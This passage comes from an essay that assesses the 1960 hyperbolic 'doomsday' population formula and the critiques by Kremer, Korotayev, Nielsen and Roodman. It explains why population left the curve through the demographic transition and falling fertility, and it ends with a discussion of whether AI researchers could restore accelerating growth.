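These numbers are much less impressive than they sound. For the year 1 the formula gives a world product of $4.3 billion, while Maddison's estimate is $102.5 billion, nearly 24 times as much. The formula's output would come to $19 per person for the year, given his estimate of 231 million people. The population curve is closer, but its 81 million is still only about a third of his figure. Such errors barely lower R², because it adds up squared differences in dollars or people, and a miss of $98 billion in the year 1 is tiny next to an output of some $16,000 billion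 in 1973. Almost any curve that climbs steeply at the right moment will score well. A simple hyperbola for world product that becomes infinite in 1987 scored 0.9956, and a squared hyperbola for population that becomes infinite in 2065 scored 0.9963.

Roodman, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, noted that every model fits if one draws a curve through the levels and treats the deviations from it as error. Kremer's regression on growth rates was a harder test, because the rates could have been flat even though population was rising. Korotayev and Malkov ran a comparable test, plotting population growth against the surplus per person, and found a correlation of 0.96. That is better evidence than the 0.9986, though Maddison's incomes for the early centuries are close to an assumed subsistence level.

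They also ran the two equations forward from the year 1 and reported an R² of 0.9986 for world product and 0.992 for population. But with the constants as printed, the equations reach infinity around 1600, so one of the constants is presumably a misprint. If a were about a fifth smaller, the run would continue past 1973. The starting surplus is also sensitive to their guess of $440 for m. Subtracting that from Maddison's income of $444.225 leaves a surplus of $4.225. Had they guessed $430, population would have started out growing more than three times as fast.

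Korotayev's more lasting contribution may be his answer to the question he had put to von Foerster's group, about how Tasmania and Central Asia could have formed a single system. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* he replies that they did not have to. Wheat, cattle, the plough and iron spread across Eurasia and North Africa, where most people lived, and Tasmania's 4,000 inhabitants made no difference to the world total. This suits Kremer's model, which requires ideas to spread but not people to form coalitions. Korotayev goes further and takes hyperbolic growth before the year 1 as evidence that most of humanity already belonged to one system, an inference that relies heavily on the weakest population figures.

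### Nielsen's objection

Ron Nielsen of Griffith University in Australia accepts that world population grew hyperbolically, but rejects the explanation that more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. Nielsen (2016), in *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, calls this reasoning circular because it explains one unknown process by another. He argues that sex and death, not technology, determine the size of a population. He also doubts that population can have stayed at a limit set by technology for thousands of years, since nobody can measure what that limit was.

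The last point is good, and it applies to Kremer as much as to Korotayev. The charge of circularity is weaker, because a feedback loop can explain growth if each link holds. Interest raises a bank balance, for example, and the higher balance earns more interest. Procreation doesn't explain the curve by itself, since constant birth and death rates give exponential growth, as von Foerster and his colleagues showed in their first equation.

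Nielsen also makes an algebraic argument, but it depends on the choice of units. Korotayev and Malkov estimated a/b at 1.04. Nielsen treats this as equal to 1 and concludes that their two equations are the same and that the surplus is just population under another name. The ratio is measured in millions of people per dollar, so it would have been 1,040 if Korotayev and Malkov had counted people in thousands. The surplus is a separate quantity with its own data, however poor.

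Nielsen made the same complaint about Korotayev's 2005 model, in which the second variable was technology. He quotes a private reply from 2015 in which Korotayev wrote, "I agree with what you wrote." As far as Nielsen could tell, Korotayev never corrected the published article.

Nielsen's *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) describes two major transitions, each from one hyperbola to another, and denies that there was any stagnation for the Industrial Revolution to end. Allowing breaks improves the fit but gives up much of what made the 1960 formula striking, which was that one curve covered everything.

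### A smooth curve or separate steps

The farming era should help distinguish the two accounts. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up throughout the era as population rises, while in Hanson's second model it stays at 0.076 percent a year. Kremer's figures give 5 million people in 5000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 545 million in 1600. Growth averaged 0.071 percent a year in the first of these periods and 0.073 percent in the second, whereas on a hyperbola it would have been several times faster in the second. With these dates, the averages are closer to Hanson's model. If the first period begins in 10,000 BCE instead, with 4 million people, its average falls to 0.037 percent and growth does accelerate. The result therefore depends on when farming is taken to have begun, and on early figures that Garfinkel traced to one speculative paragraph. Hanson himself, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls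 the data on foragers and early farmers pretty poor.

Fitting hyperbolas to separate periods does not settle the question either. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that data for the years 0 to 500 imply a singularity between 1700 and 2000, data for 500 to 1000 imply one around 2100, and data for 1300 to 1950 imply one in the late twentieth century. A single smooth curve should give the same date for every period, so a spread of four centuries could mean that the curve is wrong or only that the data are noisy.

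The two models are also closer than their shapes suggest. A hyperbola is the sum of exponentials of every possible growth rate, equally weighted, while Hanson's plain sum uses four exponentials. He needed the unnamed 58-year mode to get from farming to industry, and including it moved his model slightly towards the smooth curve. The models still differ on whether a few rates dominated for long periods, with little in between.

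Some recent work favours an abrupt break in growth but doesn't rule out a smooth hyperbolic curve. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, because the world product figures from then on best fit a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values make up most of the total. But a squared hyperbola sampled at regular intervals would also produce a power law, with an exponent of 1.5, close to Naudé's estimate of about 1.6. His method can therefore suggest when fast growth began, but not whether it began abruptly.

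Data for the last two centuries are better. Roodman found that his smooth model poorly fits both the nineteenth-century surge and the steady growth of recent decades. A new growth mode would produce this pattern of a jump followed by steady growth. But Kremer's model could also explain the steady growth. If people start having fewer children as they grow richer, extra output no longer leads to more inventors, and growth stops accelerating.

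## From the 1960s to 2026: why population left the curve

According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, eight years after the *Science* article. The 1960 formula implied 1.7 percent for that year, so population was still growing faster than the formula implied when growth began to slow. The formula's rate kept rising and overtook the actual rate in about 1974. Population itself took another twenty years to drop below the curve.

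| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual against formula | Formula's growth per year, next decade | Actual growth per year, next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.02 | +8% | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.69 | +13% | 1.91% | 1.86% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.45 | +12% | 2.38% | 1.81% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.33 | +6% | 3.13% | 1.46% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.17 | −10% | 4.61% | 1.29% |
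| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | −36% | 8.89% | 1.16% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | −70% | – | – |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's table, and the later ones come from current United Nations estimates. Interpolating between 1990 and 2000 puts the crossing in about 1994. That agrees with MacEachern, who told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, halfway to doomsday.

The formula owes its reputation for accuracy partly to luck. According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), it was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. That is plausible, since many of those projections were too low. But the formula was also too low, and in the 1970s it was off by more than the 7 percent scatter of the original fit. It came close in 1990 only because growth had run ahead of the formula in the 1960s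 and then fallen behind it, so the two errors were cancelling out.

Critics did not foresee this either. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). But it took three decades before anyone could demonstrate this by comparing the formula with population totals.

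### Birchenall's assessment

The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast for *Science* in October 2026, in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Slashdot quotes him calling it "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), a news report that draws on his article, dates the weakening of the link between population size and growth to the mid-1960s. It also reports that United Nations figures through 2023 weaken the correlation Kremer found. The new observations cover very little of the million years, but they include the largest populations, so they strongly influence the result.

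Adding the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s to Kremer's 37 periods lowers the slope of his unweighted regression from 0.524 to about 0.29 and its R² from 0.92 to 0.67.

Kremer's simple model plainly fails from the 1960s on, when population left the hyperbolic curve. But he already knew in 1993 that growth had levelled off, and he had a second model to explain it.

### Deaths fell before births

The circumstances Birchenall calls exceptional were the middle of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Suppose that in a poor country, for every thousand people, 40 die and 40 are born each year, so the population stays constant. Medicine, sanitation and better food then cut deaths to 15 per thousand, while couples keep having as many children as their parents did. The population now grows by 2.5 percent a year. A generation or more later, births fall too, and growth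 slows.

In 1960 much of the world was in the fast stage. Growth had been rising mainly because death rates were falling, which can raise growth only so far. With roughly 35 births a year per thousand people, as there were around 1960, population could not have grown by more than 3.5 percent a year even if nobody had died. The growth rate given by the formula passes 3.5 percent in the late 1990s. For population to stay on the curve after that, women would have needed to have more children, but they were having fewer.

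Thomas Malthus made much the same mistake in 1798. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a history blog post, argues that he extrapolated from an unusual period, the beginning of the fast stage.

Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his coauthors had called for a cut of about this size, but the population is still growing because death rates fell further after 1960 and the large generations born when growth was fast are still having children. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, using United Nations data, puts the population at 8.25 billion in October 2025, up 69 million, or 0.8 percent, from a year earlier.

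### Kremer's fuller model

The transition describes what happened to births without explaining why couples came to want fewer of them. Kremer's explanation is income.

In Kremer's fuller model, population no longer adjusts instantly to technology. It grows at a rate n(y) that depends on income per person, y. At very low incomes, population shrinks because so many people die. At the steady level ȳ, it is constant. Above ȳ, the growth rate rises with income up to a threshold, y*, and then falls.

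Income can stay constant only if population keeps pace with technology, which requires

n(y) = g p / (1−α)

The right-hand side is the simple model's growth rate, which on Kremer's slope reaches 1.6 percent a year at three billion people. Population grows that fast only if people have more income than they need to keep their numbers steady, and the income required rises as the population grows. So income and population growth rise slowly together for a long time.

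This cannot continue, because the population growth rate n(y) has a maximum, reached at income y*. Once g p / (1−α) exceeds n(y*), population cannot grow fast enough at any income to offset the gains from new technology. Income then rises faster and passes y*, after which every further gain in income slows population growth.

If the maximum growth rate is the 2.1 percent of 1968, Kremer's slope reaches it at roughly four billion people, a level the world passed in the mid-1970s. Growth turned down at about 3.5 billion, which is fairly close. But the agreement is not independent evidence, because Kremer estimated the slope from the same growth rates.

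Kremer showed that income must eventually pass y* wherever the economy starts, given mild conditions on the research equation. He assumed that population growth falls beyond y*, based on surveys of the evidence and several theories of why richer people have fewer children. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, especially if women's wages rise relative to men's. Education and changes in how the generations support each other may also matter. Like Kapitza, Kremer put the slowdown into his equations, but he tied it to income, which can be measured. He expected growth to decline because of higher incomes and lower fertility rather than overpopulation or environmental collapse.

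The model also implies that technology keeps advancing after population growth starts to slow. This has held up reasonably well, since, as Roodman points out, economic growth has slowed less than population growth.

In 1993 the slowdown was barely visible in the statistics. Kremer tested for a break at 1970 and found little sign of one when he gave long periods more weight, though he did find one without the weighting. The weighting makes sense because ten-year growth averages are much noisier than thousand-year averages. Kremer estimated that growth in a single decade typically strays about 0.3 percentage points from the fitted line. Growth in the 1980s fell short by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. He still argued that the 1980s were different, because earlier shortfalls had come with wars, epidemics or tyranny and this one came with rising income. The shortfall in the 2010s was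 2.5 points, which confirms the break but doesn't show that rising income caused it.

### Was it income?

The order in which countries went through the transition supports Kremer. Rich countries generally reached low birth rates first, and by the 1980s fertility in the developed world was below replacement.

China is the hardest case for Kremer. Its fertility fell from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, while it was still one of the poorest countries in the world. The one-child policy had not yet begun, but the government was already campaigning for later marriage and fewer births. China had more than a fifth of the world's people, so a good part of the slowdown in the 1970s, when growth fell below what the formula predicted, came from a country that had not grown rich. Some of China's decline was closer to von Foerster's "peoplo-stat" than to a household's response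 to higher wages.

Fertility also fell in countries that had not become rich first. Women in Mexico had about seven children on average in 1970 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. In *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, Pielke quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's fertility figures of 1.06 children per woman for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey. All three countries are poorer than the United States but have lower fertility, so income alone does not determine fertility.

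The usual alternatives each explain part of the decline:

- **Schooling and women's wages** can rise in a country that is still poor, so they fit Mexico or Iran better than income does. But the recent falls have been steepest among poorer and less educated women.
- **Child survival** helps explain why births follow deaths down. Parents who expect all their children to live need fewer births to end up with the same family. By itself, though, this would leave as many surviving children as before, and could not take fertility below replacement.
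- **Contraception** helps couples have the number of children they want, but does not explain why they want one or two instead of five. French couples were already having fewer children around 1800, long before modern contraceptives and while France was poorer than Britain.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, looked for a common cause of falling fertility in data on 236 countries since 1950. They separated a component shared by all countries, which peaked in 1978, from trends specific to each country. The national trends are what lower fertility now, and 219 of them point downwards and none is levelling off. None of the factors they examined (income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation) explained the pattern. They think smartphones are speeding up the decline more than causing it.

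They suggest that the cause is modernity itself, though they call this speculative. A society of large organisations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, even where incomes are low. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in these pressures can move the average a long way. Fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3 if half of all women have one child fewer. But modernity covers almost everything that has spread around the world since 1950, so it is hard to think of a result that would count against this explanation.

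Kremer could reply that his "income" always stood for a bundle that included education and women's wages, and that these now rise before countries reach high incomes. His general idea would then hold, but without a fixed threshold, because y* would have to be much lower in Colombia today than it was in the United States. The falling part of his n(y) may not last either. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect richer and better educated people to have more children than their poorer compatriots, and think the richest nations may end up with the highest fertility, though still below replacement.

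### Near or below replacement

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* puts it at over five in the 1960s and reports that more than two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below replacement.

The usual replacement figure of 2.1 applies to countries where nearly all girls survive to have children. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the figure for the whole world at about 2.20. They believe fertility has already fallen to about that level and is probably below it, while the United Nations expects it to fall below replacement in about two decades. In an earlier interview with Thompson, in *The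 Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde named 2023 as the first year below replacement.

The estimates are so close to the threshold that nobody can be sure of the year, but recent birth counts favour the lower figure. In 37 countries, parents had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the United Nations had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent.

Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls to replacement, because so many people are young adults. The United Nations expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect about 9 billion around 2056. Both are far below the 14 billion at which Kapitza's preferred curve levels off.

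### Fewer people, fewer ideas

If more people produce more ideas, a shrinking population should produce fewer. In Kremer's simple research equation, technology grows at the rate g p, so progress slows as population p falls, and total future progress can be limited. Suppose technology grows by 1 percent a year today and population starts to fall by 1 percent a year. Technology would then approach a limit of about 2.7 times its present level. If existing technology does not help produce new technology (φ = 0 in Charles Jones's version), the limit is only twice the present level.

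Jones later examined the case of a population that shrinks indefinitely, in which living standards level off while the number of people falls towards zero. Kremer had written in 1993 that if n(y) stays negative at high incomes, population approaches zero whatever the value of φ, though he generally assumed that n(y) would not stay negative.

Both results assume that a constant share of people do research. That share is small and could rise for a long time, which would postpone the slowdown. Kremer also warned against reading his model as an argument for increasing the population, since it leaves out exhaustible resources and any ultimate limit to technology.

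Lower birth rates have not reduced GDP, according to research by the economist Andrew Scott and colleagues, which he discusses with Straus in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) describes part of that evidence, which compares local labour markets in the United States between 1950 and 2020. A district with few births can use ideas from everywhere else, as Belgium does in Kremer's example, so we cannot infer from this comparison what happens when the whole world has fewer inventors.

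### AI as a source of researchers

In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander, crediting Paul Christiano, argued that the demographic transition had cut one link in Kremer's feedback loop. Wealth used to produce more people, and therefore more researchers, but now people have smaller families as they get richer. If AI systems can do research, money can buy more researchers again. In Kremer's equation, p would then count AI systems as well as people, and y* would no longer limit how fast p grows.

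The argument relies on Kremer's early data and so shares their weaknesses. If growth simply jumped around the Industrial Revolution, as Garfinkel thinks possible, the long history gives little reason to expect restoring the link to make growth accelerate.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) object on other grounds. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding, but expect the economy to turn them into output slowly. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, which would still be well above the growth of recent decades in advanced economies. Their objection is about timing, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.
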